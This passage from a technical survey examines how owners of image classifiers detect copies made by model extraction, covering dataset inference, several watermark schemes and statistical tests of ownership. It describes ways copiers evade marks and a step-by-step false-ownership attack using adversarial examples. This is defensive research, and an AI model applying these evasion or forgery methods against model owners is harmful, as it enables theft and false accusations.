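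Maini and colleagues tested this on copies trained with 500,000 unlabelled images. They measured the p-value, which is the probability of so large a difference arising by chance. With ten private images from CIFAR-10, it was about 0.0001 for a copy trained on hard labels and 0.675 for an independent model. Ten images were not enough on CIFAR-100, where copies trained on either hard or soft labels gave p-values of about 0.1. Checking 100 images took fewer than 30,000 queries, which would cost less than $15 at $0.50 per 1,000.

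The copier in the running example used only 10,000 queries, one fiftieth as many as in these tests. Maini and colleagues expect a copy to be easier to identify the more its maker queried the original, so a copy made with so few queries might be harder to identify.

### False accusations and missed copies

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found that the method can accuse an innocent developer. In the linear model, with the threshold halfway between the averages for stolen and independent models, the probability of a false accusation is

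1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

where k is the number of private records used in the check, m is the number in the training set, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. With 50,000 training records and ten noise features, checking ten records gives a false accusation 49% of the time. Checking 10,000 lowers this to 31%, and even using all 50,000 leaves it at 13%. A stricter threshold would reduce false accusations but miss more copies. More noise features would make the test more reliable, but Szyller and colleagues show that when the useful features are weak, a model with many noise features is not accurate enough to be worth stealing.

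Their experiment with real networks is stronger evidence. In the original study, the independent CIFAR-10 model had learned from the same public images that the owner used to calibrate the test, which made it look easier to recognise as independent than a real competitor's model would be. Szyller and colleagues split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs in half and trained one model on each half. The second model had never seen the first owner's photographs or answers, yet with ten private images the test flagged it as stolen, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. Using more images strengthened the false result, and calibrating the test with more data or a larger network did not prevent it. Szyller and colleagues explain that models trained on similar data have similar margins, even if they share no records.

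A thief can also evade the test. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on the owner's dataset, but altered the images during training to make the model resist small changes to its inputs. This changed the margins enough to make the test inconclusive, but also reduced accuracy from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. The researchers argue that a thief with only query access could do the same, though they did not test it.

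Dataset inference would be a poor choice for the hospital in the earlier example. The hospital could falsely accuse another hospital that trained a classifier on its own similar scans. To check a suspect model through its API, the first hospital would also have to send patients' scans to the company it suspects. Cryptographic methods can let a model answer queries without its operator seeing them, but that company would have to install the software.

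## Watermarks designed to carry over into a copy

An ordinary trigger set does not carry over into a copy if the copier never sends a trigger image, because the copier then receives none of the planted answers. A watermark can reach such a copy only through the answers to ordinary queries. The owner can arrange this during training by making the model recognise triggers with the same internal features it uses for its task. Alternatively, the owner can leave the model unchanged and alter some answers before the customer receives them.

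### Entangling the triggers with the task

Suppose the owner of a handwritten-digit classifier adds a small white square to some images of 1s and labels them 9. With an ordinary trigger set, the network can learn these marked 1s separately from real 9s. Jia and colleagues prevent this with entangled watermarks, which involve training the network so that its internal response to a marked 1 resembles its response to a real 9.

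Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Jia and colleagues take N such points, some from marked 1s and the others from real 9s, and measure how well the two groups mix with the soft nearest neighbour loss:

SNNL = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ Σ_{j in i's group} e^(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/T) / Σ_k e^(−‖x_i − x_k‖²/T) ]

Here x_i is the point for image i, and ‖x_i − x_j‖ is the distance between two points. The number T sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. The upper sum covers the other points in the same group as i, and the lower sum covers all the other points in both groups.

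If the marked 1s form a cluster of their own, almost all of a point's near neighbours belong to its own group. The fraction is then close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If the groups are equally large and thoroughly mixed, the fraction is about a half and the loss is about 0.69. A higher value means more mixing, so the owner subtracts it from the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = L_CE − κ Σ_l SNNL_l

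L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, the sum runs over the network's layers, and κ sets the weight of mixing relative to accuracy. Training alternates between several batches of ordinary digits, with κ set to zero, and one batch of marked 1s and real 9s, all labelled 9.

Units that respond to real 9s then also respond to marked 1s. The answers a copier gets from the model include many 9s, and a copy that learns to recognise them with similar features will tend to classify marked 1s as 9s too. But the copy may learn different features, so only experiments can show how much of the watermark it inherits.

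The table compares entangled triggers with the ordinary ones that Jia and colleagues tested in the same way. The success rates again have the rate for an unmarked model subtracted, and the last column shows how much less accurate the original model was with entangled triggers than with ordinary ones.

| Data | Entangled, original | Entangled, copy | Ordinary, copy | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
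| MNIST | 99.90% | 65.68% | 0.31% | 0.12 |
| FashionMNIST | 87.83% | 58.10% | 8.96% | 0.17 |
| Speech Commands | 96.49% | 41.65% | 3.55% | 0.61 |
| FashionMNIST, deeper network | 94.24% | 24.63% | 5.68% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.74% | 18.74% | 7.83% | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.87% | 21.55% | 8.31% | 0.26 |

On average, the copies kept 38.39% of the entangled triggers and 5.77% of the ordinary ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.81 points, with most of the loss coming from the deeper network on FashionMNIST. Jia and colleagues calculate that 30 queries to a suspect model are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence when the success rate is above 23%. The weakest watermark in the table, on CIFAR-10, needs just under 100 queries, which cost about five cents at $0.50 per 1,000. However, a 95% standard would also allow one false accusation in twenty.

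The method works best on simple tasks. The last three rows of the table come from ResNets, deep networks whose layers pass their inputs forward alongside their outputs. Jia and colleagues found that forcing marked images of one class to mix with real images of another made these networks confuse the classes, so they took the trigger images from a different collection, such as house numbers for the CIFAR-10 model. The results also varied between runs, by about 22 points either side of the average on Speech Commands and 12 on CIFAR-10. Some copies probably kept too little of the mark for the owner to recognise.

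### Triggers made from ordinary photographs

A white square has nothing to do with recognising digits. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTracer*, blame such foreign features for the loss of earlier marks, and build their triggers entirely from the kinds of images that a copier would send. For the ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier, the method works as follows:

1. Train an unmarked model, average its internal features for each class, and sort the ten averages into four clusters.
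2. Take the class nearest the centre of each cluster. These were aeroplane, cat, horse and truck.
3. Shrink one photograph from each of these classes to a quarter of its size and join the four into a single image.
4. Label this composite with the class that the unmarked model considers least likely, which was "frog".
5. Train the model to be sold on ordinary photographs and composites together.

The clustering spreads the four classes across the whole task. A copy that learns to recognise aeroplanes, cats, horses and trucks will have most of the features it needs to respond to a composite.

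The training loss also draws the composites towards real frogs:

L = L_task + L_mark + 0.01 · L_intra + 3 · L_inter

L_task and L_mark are the classification losses for ordinary photographs and composites, respectively. L_intra is the average squared distance between the model's output for an image and the centre of its class. L_inter penalises an output that comes too close to the centre of any other class. Since the composites count as frogs, training pulls them towards the other frogs and pushes them away from the remaining nine classes.

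To select the triggers most likely to work, the owner then rehearses the theft by training a copy on the marked model's outputs. A composite passes if both the marked model and this rehearsal copy classify it as a frog and the unmarked model does not. Of those that pass, the owner keeps the 2,000 that the rehearsal copy classifies with the highest confidence.

Yang and colleagues measured what each part of the method contributes on CIFAR-10. Training on composites without the two coupling terms gave a success rate of 82.30% in a copy. Adding the coupling terms raised it to 94.61%, and selecting the triggers raised it further to 98.75%. Most of the effect therefore came from using composites as trigger images rather than from the coupling terms.

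### Where DeepTracer draws the line

The owner declares a suspect model stolen if it gives the planted answer to more than 20% of the selected triggers. Yang and colleagues chose this threshold after measuring many marked and unmarked models. The unmarked model used in the selection scored 0%, but this is weak evidence because the selection discards any trigger that this model calls a frog. The separately trained models are better evidence, and all of them scored well below 20%. Four of the five kinds of unmarked model scored below 1%, and the fifth, trained on images with pasted-in patches, scored 4.50%. Models with similar watermarks of their own scored between 3.29% and 7.64%, with the highest score coming from a model with a DeepTracer mark made from different classes.

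The table below gives results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for the Knockoff and data-free attacks, and for an attack that alters a few in-distribution images. Each cell gives the soft-label result, then the hard-label result. The last column gives results for entangled watermarks, which Yang and colleagues tested in the same way.

| Data | Attack | Accuracy of copy | DeepTracer success | Entangled success |
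|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Altered images | 66.32% / 57.98% | 82.05% / 77.10% | 79.75% / 71.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff | 75.87% / 67.01% | 98.75% / 74.70% | 13.02% / 4.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | Data-free | 25.85% / 16.69% | 100% / 97.15% | 0.98% / 34.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Altered images | 25.71% / 14.07% | 37.25% / 31.50% | 0% / 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Knockoff | 31.44% / 34.18% | 100% / 100% | 27.60% / 1.04% |
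| CIFAR-100 | Data-free | 3.53% / 5.18% | 34.55% / 75.60% | 0.26% / 0% |

DeepTracer passed its threshold in every row, and the watermark had little effect on the original model's accuracy, which rose by 0.28 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.95 on CIFAR-100 and by up to 1.78 on the much larger ImageNet collection. But many of the copies would be useless to a thief, because the data-free ones did only slightly better than guessing, while the originals were right on 85.59% of CIFAR-10 images and 50.72% of CIFAR-100 images.

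Copying with genuine CIFAR-10 photographs is a more dangerous attack, as it produced copies with an accuracy of about 83%, close to the original's. The watermark's success rate was 83.45% when the copy had the same network design as the original. It fell to 42.30% with DenseNet161, a much deeper design, although that copy was just as accurate. This was still well above the threshold, but lower than the 99.65% reached in a less accurate copy made with CIFAR-100 photographs. Yang and colleagues suggest that a copy learns more of the features in the composites from more varied photographs.

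The success rate also depends on the number of queries. In a Knockoff attack on CIFAR-10, it was above 90% with a million queries or more, but only 31.45% with 200,000. Yang and colleagues call 200,000 a small budget, and their smallest test used 100,000. The copier in the running example sends only 10,000, so it is unclear whether the mark would appear in that copy at all.

### Planting wrong answers in the copier's data

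The owner can avoid retraining the model by marking its answers instead of the model itself. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) proposes a filter between the model and its customers that returns wrong answers to a small share of queries. A copy trained on all the answers learns these mistakes, and the owner later checks whether a suspect model repeats them.

The filter uses a keyed hash to decide which answers to change. The hash turns an input and a secret key into a 256-bit number that nobody without the key can predict. If the first 128 bits, read as a number, are less than r × 2¹²⁸, the customer gets a wrong answer. This happens for a fraction r of inputs, so r = 0.001 would change about one answer in a thousand. The other 128 bits determine how the filter shuffles the scores of the leading classes, which might turn "ship" into "truck".

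The same photograph always gives the same hash, and so the same answer. If the filter made a fresh random choice each time, a copier could send every photograph three times and keep the majority answer, which would nearly always be correct. Comparing answers between accounts doesn't help the copier either, because the hash depends only on the photograph and the key.

A copier could still change one pixel, which would produce an unrelated hash and probably the correct answer. Szyller and colleagues therefore suggest hashing a simplified version of the model's internal features, which hardly vary between near-identical images. In a test on handwritten digits with small alterations, this kept at least 85% of the planted answers consistent. However, their experiments with real extraction attacks used the plain hash.

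Large networks can memorise a few arbitrary labels along with the rest of their training data, so the mistakes carry over into the copy. The table shows six attacks. In the first three rows, the copier used small networks and mostly artificial queries. In the last three, the copier used a larger network and ImageNet photographs. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and Caltech-256 contains photographs of objects in 256 classes.

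| Data | Queries | Wrong answers planted | Share of answers | Accuracy of copy | Watermark success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25,600 | 109 | 0.426% | 78.93% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 25,520 | 47 | 0.184% | 61.43% | 98.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 160,000 | 109 | 0.068% | 60.95% | 71.17% |
| GTSRB | 100,000 | 47 | 0.047% | 97.72% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 109 | 0.109% | 88.41% | 100% |
| Caltech-256 | 100,000 | 27 | 0.027% | 71.98% | 93.54% |

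For the GTSRB copy made with 100,000 queries, the paper reports a success rate of 100% in its main results but 72.54% in an appendix. Both rates exceed the 50% match on planted answers that Szyller and colleagues require.

The share of wrong answers depends on how many queries the owner expects a copier to need. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, Szyller and colleagues assumed 100,000. At the same rate, the copier in the running example, who sends 10,000 photographs, would receive only about 11 wrong answers. To plant all 109 in those 10,000 answers, the filter would have to falsify about 1.1% of them.

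The filter treats all customers alike, so honest customers get wrong answers at the same rate as copiers, which is between one in 235 and one in 3,700 at the rates in the table. People sorting holiday photographs would not notice, but the hospital in the earlier example could hardly accept a system that deliberately returns a false diagnosis for one scan in a thousand. Sending the scan again would not help, because with the keyed hash the system would return the same false diagnosis.

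### Tracing a copy to a customer account

Customers send different photographs, so each receives a different set of wrong answers. DAWN keeps a list of these answers and the matching images for every account. The owner publishes a dated cryptographic commitment to the model and to each list, and commits to updated lists as customers send more queries. When a suspect model appears, a trusted judge sends it the images from these lists. If it repeats most of the wrong answers on one account's list, the answers sold to that account probably helped to train it.

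DAWN plants as many as 109 wrong answers for a model with ten classes because Szyller and colleagues assumed a million customers. With that many customers' lists to check, a short list could match an innocent model by accident. Fewer wrong answers are enough when there are more classes, because an accidental match is less likely. Testing 100,000 lists of 27 images took an estimated seven hours on one graphics processor.

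If a mark from entangled watermarks or DeepTracer is found in a copy, it shows which model the answers came from. It can't identify the account that obtained them, because every customer queries the same marked model.

A copier who opens several accounts weakens the trace. The combined data still contain all the wrong answers, because the hash does not depend on the account, but each account's list is shorter. Szyller and colleagues would compensate by raising the share of wrong answers in proportion to the number of accounts. For Caltech-256, this would cover 35 accounts with under 1% of answers wrong. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, the same protection would require about 3.8%. They also suggest requiring a verified telephone number or credit card to make extra accounts harder to open.

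The trace could also point to the wrong customer. Suppose an honest customer and a copier both send photographs from the same public collection. They would receive the same wrong answers for the photographs they share, and the copy would repeat mistakes from both customers' lists. Under the rules Szyller and colleagues propose, the judge would name both accounts as culprits. They do not discuss this case, but it seems likely to arise with popular public collections. Even a correct trace identifies only an account. Someone may have opened it under a false name, or its owner may have passed the answers on.

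### Marking answers by their similarity to secret samples

*Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also marks the answers without retraining the model, but it spreads the mark over many answers instead of planting isolated mistakes. The idea came from an earlier scheme, MEA-Defender, which trains composite triggers into the model. Xu, Fang and colleagues noticed that ordinary photographs somewhat resembling a trigger receive a higher score for the planted class. A copy can learn this pattern from ordinary photographs and extend it to the triggers, even though the copier never sent a trigger.

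Neural Honeytrace produces the same pattern artificially. The owner makes a set of secret composite images and chooses a planted class. For each query, the system calculates

s = d − average squared distance from the query to the secret images

using the original model's internal features to measure distance. The owner chooses the number d, and the system limits s to between 0 and 1, so a query very like the secret images has an s near 1. If the original model is at least 95% confident in its answer, the system replaces s with s², which is smaller. This spares customers who send clear, typical images.

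The system then changes the answer in two ways. It first mixes the original scores with typical scores for the planted class:

mixed scores = (1 − s^α) · original scores + s^α · planted-class scores

It also replaces the whole answer with the planted class with probability s^β. Xu and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 3. At s = 0.5, the planted class makes up a quarter of the mixture, and the chance of a full replacement is 12.5%. If the model was confident, s falls to 0.25, and these figures fall to about 6% and about 1.6%.

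The random replacements are meant for copiers who get only hard labels. Mixing the scores slightly usually leaves the top class unchanged, so the hard label stays the same. With random replacements, copiers get the planted class more often for queries that resemble the secret images, and a copy trained on thousands of answers can learn this tendency.

The table shows Knockoff attacks with 50,000 photographs from other collections. CUB-200 contains photographs of birds in 200 species.

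| Data | Accuracy of original | Labels | Accuracy of copy | Watermark success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.37% | Soft | 83.23% | 65.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.37% | Hard | 81.60% | 47.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.10% | Soft | 46.97% | 52.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.10% | Hard | 45.46% | 76.40% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.97% | Soft | 74.83% | 59.60% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.97% | Hard | 70.09% | 38.60% |
| CUB-200 | 80.13% | Soft | 42.61% | 52.80% |
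| CUB-200 | 80.13% | Hard | 36.49% | 46.40% |

The mark survived with both kinds of label. Across attacks designed to get around defences, its lowest success rate on any of the four collections was 20.40%. The researchers calculated that an owner would need 1,857 queries to prove ownership to a strict standard at that rate, compared with 193,252 at MEA-Defender's lowest rate of 2%.

The altered answers also made the copies less accurate. With soft labels, copies of CIFAR-100 models were about 65% to 67% accurate under other watermarking schemes, but 46.97% accurate under this one. On CUB-200 the gap was over 30 points. The original model's accuracy fell less. It was 80.13% on CUB-200, about two and a half points below models marked with MEA-Defender, and on CIFAR-10 it was slightly higher than with any of the other schemes. Xu and colleagues do not list the accuracy of unmarked models, so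 exactly how much accuracy customers lose is uncertain.

The copier with in-distribution photographs again does best. When it queried the CIFAR-10 model with CIFAR-10 images, the watermark's success rate fell to 29.20% with soft labels and 22.20% with hard labels, while the copies were 89.37% and 89.06% accurate, respectively. The rule that leaves confident answers unchanged to protect honest customers probably helps this copier too.

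Hard labels often weaken a mark, but how much depends on the data and the scheme. Xu and colleagues use information theory to explain why other marks fail with hard labels. They argue that a hard label can carry only the answer, so adding a mark must cause errors. Their own results show that marks don't always do worse with hard labels. On CUB-200, MEA-Defender achieved a success rate of 97.60% with hard labels and only 69.40% with soft ones.

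### What rival researchers measured

The results for DeepTracer and Neural Honeytrace come from their own designers. Other teams tested entangled watermarks and DAWN, but mainly to show that a newer scheme does better, so they had little reason to tune the older ones carefully.

Both rival teams found entangled watermarks weak when the copy was trained on hard labels. For a Knockoff attack on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues measured a watermark success rate of 39.90% with soft labels and 8.90% with hard ones, while Yang and colleagues measured 13.02% and 4.67%. On CIFAR-100 with hard labels, neither team found more than about 1%. Yang and colleagues also reported much larger changes in the original model's accuracy, with losses of 5.17 points on FashionMNIST and 4.14 on CIFAR-10 but a gain of 7.42 on CIFAR-100. A watermark is unlikely to improve accuracy that much, so these figures probably also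 reflect differences in training.

Xu and colleagues reported that DAWN succeeded 43% to 50% of the time against most attacks, far below the 93.54% to 100% that its designers reported for larger networks. The difference probably comes from how they tested it. They assumed that a copier sends half of all the queries the service receives, and they appear to have tested the copy on the wrong answers given to all customers. The copy could not have learned wrong answers that were given only to other customers. DAWN avoids this problem by keeping a separate list of wrong answers for each account.

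They also got a more worrying result for DAWN when the copier sent three altered versions of each photograph and averaged the answers. The success rate fell to 6.45% on CIFAR-10 and below 2% on the other three collections. The copies lost little accuracy, except on CUB-200, where it fell by about five points. Hashing internal features instead of pixels is meant to stop this attack. Xu and colleagues describe their version of DAWN only as random changes to labels, so they may have tested it without that protection.

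### What the owner and customers pay

Watermarks that are part of the model itself have to be added during training. Entangled watermarks increase the amount of training data by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and DeepTracer also needs an unmarked model and a rehearsal copy. If the secret leaks, the owner has to train a new model. However, the service gives every customer the model's real answers, so the only disadvantage to them is any overall loss of accuracy.

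DAWN and Neural Honeytrace can protect a model already on sale, and the owner can switch them off or change the secret at any time. Copies made earlier would still carry the old mark, so the owner should keep the old secrets to check for it. Both methods sometimes give customers answers the model did not produce. DAWN's errors are rare but can affect any customer at random, while Neural Honeytrace alters answers mainly for customers whose images resemble the secret ones. Neural Honeytrace's replacements are random as Xu and colleagues describe them, so a customer who sends the same image twice could get two different answers and become suspicious.

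Neural Honeytrace could perhaps also trace a copy to the account used to make it. An owner could assign each customer a different set of secret images without retraining the model. Xu and colleagues did not test this, and copiers with several accounts could compare the answers each account receives.

### Copiers who use only part of the answers

A copier can weaken DAWN's mark by discarding answers at random. Discarding 60% removes about 60% of the planted mistakes, so the copy would repeat only about 40% of the list, below the half that the owner requires. To keep 10,000 answers, the copier would have to buy 25,000, which costs $12.50 instead of $5. The owner could accept a lower match rate, but would then need to plant more wrong answers to avoid accidental matches. Szyller and colleagues admit that discarding answers works, but consider it unrealistic because copiers lack suitable images.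 That reasoning does not hold for a copier with a large public collection.

Discarding some answers weakens a watermark less when all the answers carry it. Neural Honeytrace had a stable success rate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for copiers who sent from 5,000 to 50,000 queries. It is the only one of the four schemes whose designers tested extraction with as few queries as in the running example. DeepTracer needs many more answers for a strong mark, as its results with 200,000 queries show.

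A copier might also want only some of the classes. Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who copied just ten of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and avoided the four used in the composites. The copy still gave the planted answer to 27.60% of the triggers, narrowly passing the threshold.

### Copiers who know the scheme

Entangled watermarks rely on keeping the trigger and the two classes secret. Jia and colleagues tested a copier who knew everything except the classes, guessed a pair, and trained the copy to separate marked images from real ones for that pair. On MNIST, a wrong guess reduced the watermark's success rate from 41.62% to 30.14%, and the right guess reduced it to 0.08%. On FashionMNIST, a wrong guess reduced it from 48.81% to 22.82%, and the right guess reduced it to 6.34%.

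Jia and colleagues argue that finding the right pair would take too much computation, because ten classes give 90 possible pairs and the copier would have to train a model for each. But this copier already knows the trigger and seems able to find the pair with much less work. The copier could add the trigger to a few images from every class and send them to the original model, whose planted answers would reveal the source and target classes within a few dozen queries. The scheme's security therefore depends on the trigger staying secret.

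Yang and colleagues tested DeepTracer against a copier who knew that the triggers combined four classes, but not which ones. This copier made random composites, gave them random labels and trained the copy further on them. The success rate dropped sharply but stayed above 40%. When the copier also knew the four classes, it fell to 27.10%. Identifying the classes is difficult without the owner's data. A copier who repeated the clustering on a stolen model found only two of the four, even with the CIFAR-10 training images.

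Neural Honeytrace tested its watermark against a copier who had examples of answers before and after the system altered them, and who trained a network to undo the changes. On CIFAR-10, the watermark's success rate fell from 65.00% to 11.80%, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 83.23% to 64.19%. It is hard to see how a customer would obtain the unaltered answers.

A copier who knows about DAWN has an easier task, because the owner's test images are the copier's own past queries. The copier can keep a record of them and have the copy's service answer differently whenever one arrives. Szyller and colleagues reply that the owner can add noise to the test images so they no longer match the record exactly. With moderate noise, all six copies still repeated more than half of the planted mistakes. Searching 100,000 stored photographs for a near match took over seven seconds per query, too slow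 for a commercial service.

The copier can also remove most of the mistakes by copying the copy. The first copy has memorised wrong answers to particular photographs but answers others normally, so a second model trained on its labels for a fresh set of photographs mostly doesn't learn the mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the second copy repeated only 11.88% of them, about what guessing would give, and its accuracy was 84.85%, compared with 88.41% for the first. Making the second copy requires no further queries to the original model. Szyller and colleagues concede that DAWN cannot stop a copier with unlimited natural images.

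DeepTracer's mark survived the same attack. After two rounds of copying with photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a public collection with 200 classes, the mark's success rate on CIFAR-10 was between 89.30% and 100%. The mark affects how a copy responds to a whole family of images, so the copy's answers to new photographs can pass the mark on to the next copy.

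## Proving that a suspect model is a copy

A suspect model that gives some of an owner's planted answers to trigger inputs may be a copy, or it may have matched them by chance. A statistical test can show how likely that many matches would be by chance, provided the owner chose the triggers honestly and knows how often independent models give the same answers.

### The significance test

The test starts from the null hypothesis, which is that someone trained the suspect model independently of the owner's. An independent model still gives the planted answer to some triggers, and the share on which it does so is the innocent hit rate, p₀. The owner sends n triggers, counts k planted answers, and calculates the p-value, the probability that an independent model would give at least k of them:

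p-value = Σ C(n, i) · p₀^i · (1 − p₀)^(n−i), summed from i = k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i triggers out of n.

Suppose the owner sends 100 triggers, the innocent hit rate is 5%, and the suspect gives 20 planted answers. An independent model would give five on average, and the p-value is about 1 in 10 million. Testing 10,000 independent models at this threshold would produce about 0.001 false accusations on average. A copy can therefore lose four fifths of its watermark and still stand out clearly. With a looser p-value threshold of 1 in 1,000, the same search could accuse about ten innocent developers.

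*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) checked this formula on classifiers that represent each input as a very long list of numbers. With 50 triggers, keeping the false positive rate below 0.1% requires 14 matches if there are ten classes, but only eight if there are 26. The paper reports 36,000 trials per dataset on models that did not carry the watermark being tested for. On FashionMNIST, 0.042% of the trials (about 15) reached 14 matches, compared with a predicted 0.029% (about 10), so the formula's prediction was close.

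### When the innocent hit rate is wrong

The formula assumes that matching one trigger doesn't make a model more likely to match another. Suppose the 100 triggers are 20 images, each in five nearly identical versions, and every model gives the same answer to all five versions. A model then needs to match only four of the 20 images to reach 20 matches, which an independent model would do 1.6% of the time. Among 10,000 independent models, about 160 would look like copies.

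The result also depends on which models the owner used to measure the rate. If those models give 5% of the planted answers but a typical competitor's model gives 10%, the true p-value for 20 hits is about 0.002, or about 20 false accusations among 10,000 such models.

An owner can avoid measuring the rate by drawing each planted answer at random, as Adi and colleagues did. If the owner draws from the nine classes other than the natural one, each draw has at most a one in nine chance of matching an independent model's answer, whatever that answer is. Because the draws are also separate from each other, the formula gives an upper limit on the p-value even if the images resemble each other or the suspect is an unusual model.

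Entangled watermarks and DeepTracer use the same planted answer for every trigger, so this argument does not apply to them. Yang and colleagues still calculate DeepTracer's false positive rate by assuming 2,000 independent triggers and a hit rate of one in ten, which gives an independent model a chance of about 1 in 10⁴⁰ of passing their 20% threshold. But the triggers are all composites with the same layout, four source classes and planted answer, so a model that classifies one as a frog will probably classify many as frogs. The low scores that Yang and colleagues measured on real independent models are much better evidence than this calculation.

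A false positive rate can seem more certain than it is when many trials reuse the same few models. *SHield* (2026), which describes a watermark for digital models of moving scenes, reports no false matches in 1,600 trials. If the trials were independent, the false positive rate would be below 0.19% with 95% confidence. However, they used only 80 models of 16 scenes. Counting each model once raises the limit to 3.68%, and counting each scene once raises it to 17.07%. Similarly, an owner who tries thousands of triggers on three competitors' models has tested only three models.

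The owner can also compute a p-value from their training records, without measuring other models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that language models memorise recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. The owner measures the probability that the suspect assigns to each example and checks whether it rises with the example's position in the owner's run. Developers usually shuffle their data, so an independent model's probabilities should not rise with that position. To get the p-value, the owner can reshuffle the positions many times and count how often a random order fits at least as well as the real one.

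In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, the p-value was about 1 in 100 million or lower for all but six. The test required no change to the original model and would work whatever data the model was trained on. However, a fine-tuned model starts from the original's parameters. A copy trained only on the original's answers may retain little trace of the order of the original's training data.

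### Why weak watermarks need more queries

If a copy's watermark success rate is p₁, then n triggers produce about n(p₁ − p₀) more planted answers than an independent model would give. The random variation in the independent model's total is about √(n·p₀(1 − p₀)). For a convincing result, the excess has to be z times this variation, where a stricter standard means a larger z. Solving for n gives

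n ≈ z² · p₀(1 − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)²

If the innocent hit rate is 10% and the standard is 1 in 1,000 (z of about 3.1), detecting a copy with a 20% success rate takes roughly 90 triggers, while detecting one with an 11% rate takes about 8,600. Even with that many triggers, the test would miss the copy about half the time, so a careful owner would send more.

Jia and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but it follows the inverse square of the gap. The formula used by Xu and colleagues has the same form:

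N = 2(Z_α/2 + Z_β)² / d²

The two Z values reflect the accepted risks of a false accusation and a missed copy, and d is the size of the gap. This is why MEA-Defender needs about a hundred times as many queries as Neural Honeytrace at their lowest success rates.

Sending 8,600 triggers would cost only $4.30 at $0.50 per 1,000 queries, but obtaining that many is harder. Repeating a trigger adds no evidence if the model always gives the same answer, and an owner using DAWN can use only the wrong answers already planted in an account's data, which numbered 27 in one experiment.

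### Forged claims

A small p-value means little if the accuser chose the triggers to fit the suspect. *MeMark* (2026) shows how easily this can happen with a watermark for spiking neural networks, which pass signals in brief pulses. An unrelated 32-bit key matched a model on 16 bits, as expected by chance. A claimant who inspected the model before picking positions and bit values to suit it matched all 32 without changing the model. A key chosen in advance would have about a 1 in 4 billion chance of matching every bit.

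The usual safeguard against false ownership claims is a dated cryptographic commitment to the triggers and answers. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that an accuser can defeat this safeguard with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. These inputs often fool other models trained for the same task, including ones trained later.

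The accuser proceeds as follows:

1. Train a model on data similar to what competitors are likely to use, along with several more models for the same task.
2. Choose 100 images and alter each one slightly until these models give a chosen wrong answer.
3. Commit to the images and answers as if they were a genuine trigger set, and have the commitment dated.
4. Wait for a competitor to release a model, then accuse the competitor of theft.

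Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and attacked six of them. Four were watermarks: the random-label triggers of Adi and colleagues, entangled watermarks, DAWN, and a "blind" watermark whose triggers look like ordinary images. The other two were dataset inference and a fingerprint made from adversarial examples that should fool only copies.

The table shows how often an innocent model gave the accuser's chosen answers. The strict threshold is the lowest score among several real copies, and the middle threshold is halfway between that score and the highest score among independent models. For dataset inference, the figures instead measure the size of the difference between private and public images. The CIFAR-10 models had different designs and shared no training images. The accuser attacked Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, using a model trained on public photographs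 of celebrities.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10, middle threshold | CIFAR-10, strict threshold | CIFAR-10, innocent model | Rekognition, middle threshold | Rekognition, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-label triggers | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% | 42.4% | 68.4% |
| Entangled watermarks | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 2.9% | 68.0% |
| Blind watermark | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% | 55.5% | 68.4% |
| DAWN | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% | 26.0% | 68.0% |
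| Adversarial fingerprint | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% | 28.5% | 68.4% |
| Dataset inference | 81.4% | 72.8% | 100% | 14.1% | 99.9% |

Every false claim passed the middle threshold, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible in practice. They write that only the blind watermark resisted false claims at the strict threshold, but DAWN also resisted them in this CIFAR-10 test. DAWN failed when the two models shared a design or training data.

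The strict threshold is also higher than a real owner could use. Liu and colleagues made their copies by fine-tuning the original model, which tends to preserve a watermark better than training a new network on the original's outputs. An owner would need a lower threshold to catch real extraction, and false claims would then pass more easily.

Some schemes could not separate copies from independent models even without an attack. On the face photographs, one copy with an entangled watermark scored 2.0%, while an independent model scored 3.7%. Dataset inference had the same problem on all three datasets, which matches the false accusations that Szyller and colleagues found.

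The attack takes little computing time. On CIFAR-10, altering the images took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and training each of the ten extra models took 18 minutes. An accuser whose model was 75.0% accurate could still pass every middle threshold against a competitor's model that was 86.3% accurate. The attack requires suitable data, so it may not work against a model trained on rare or private records. *FIT-Print* (2025) found that other fingerprinting methods are also vulnerable to false claims and proposed a fingerprint designed to resist them.

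### Dated commitments

Commitments remain necessary even though they do not stop this attack. They settle disputes in which a thief adds a second watermark to a stolen model, since the owner's commitment has the earlier date. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model whose developer had made a dated commitment. Without one, an accuser can build adversarial examples directly against the suspect model, which is much easier than building examples that will work on a future model.

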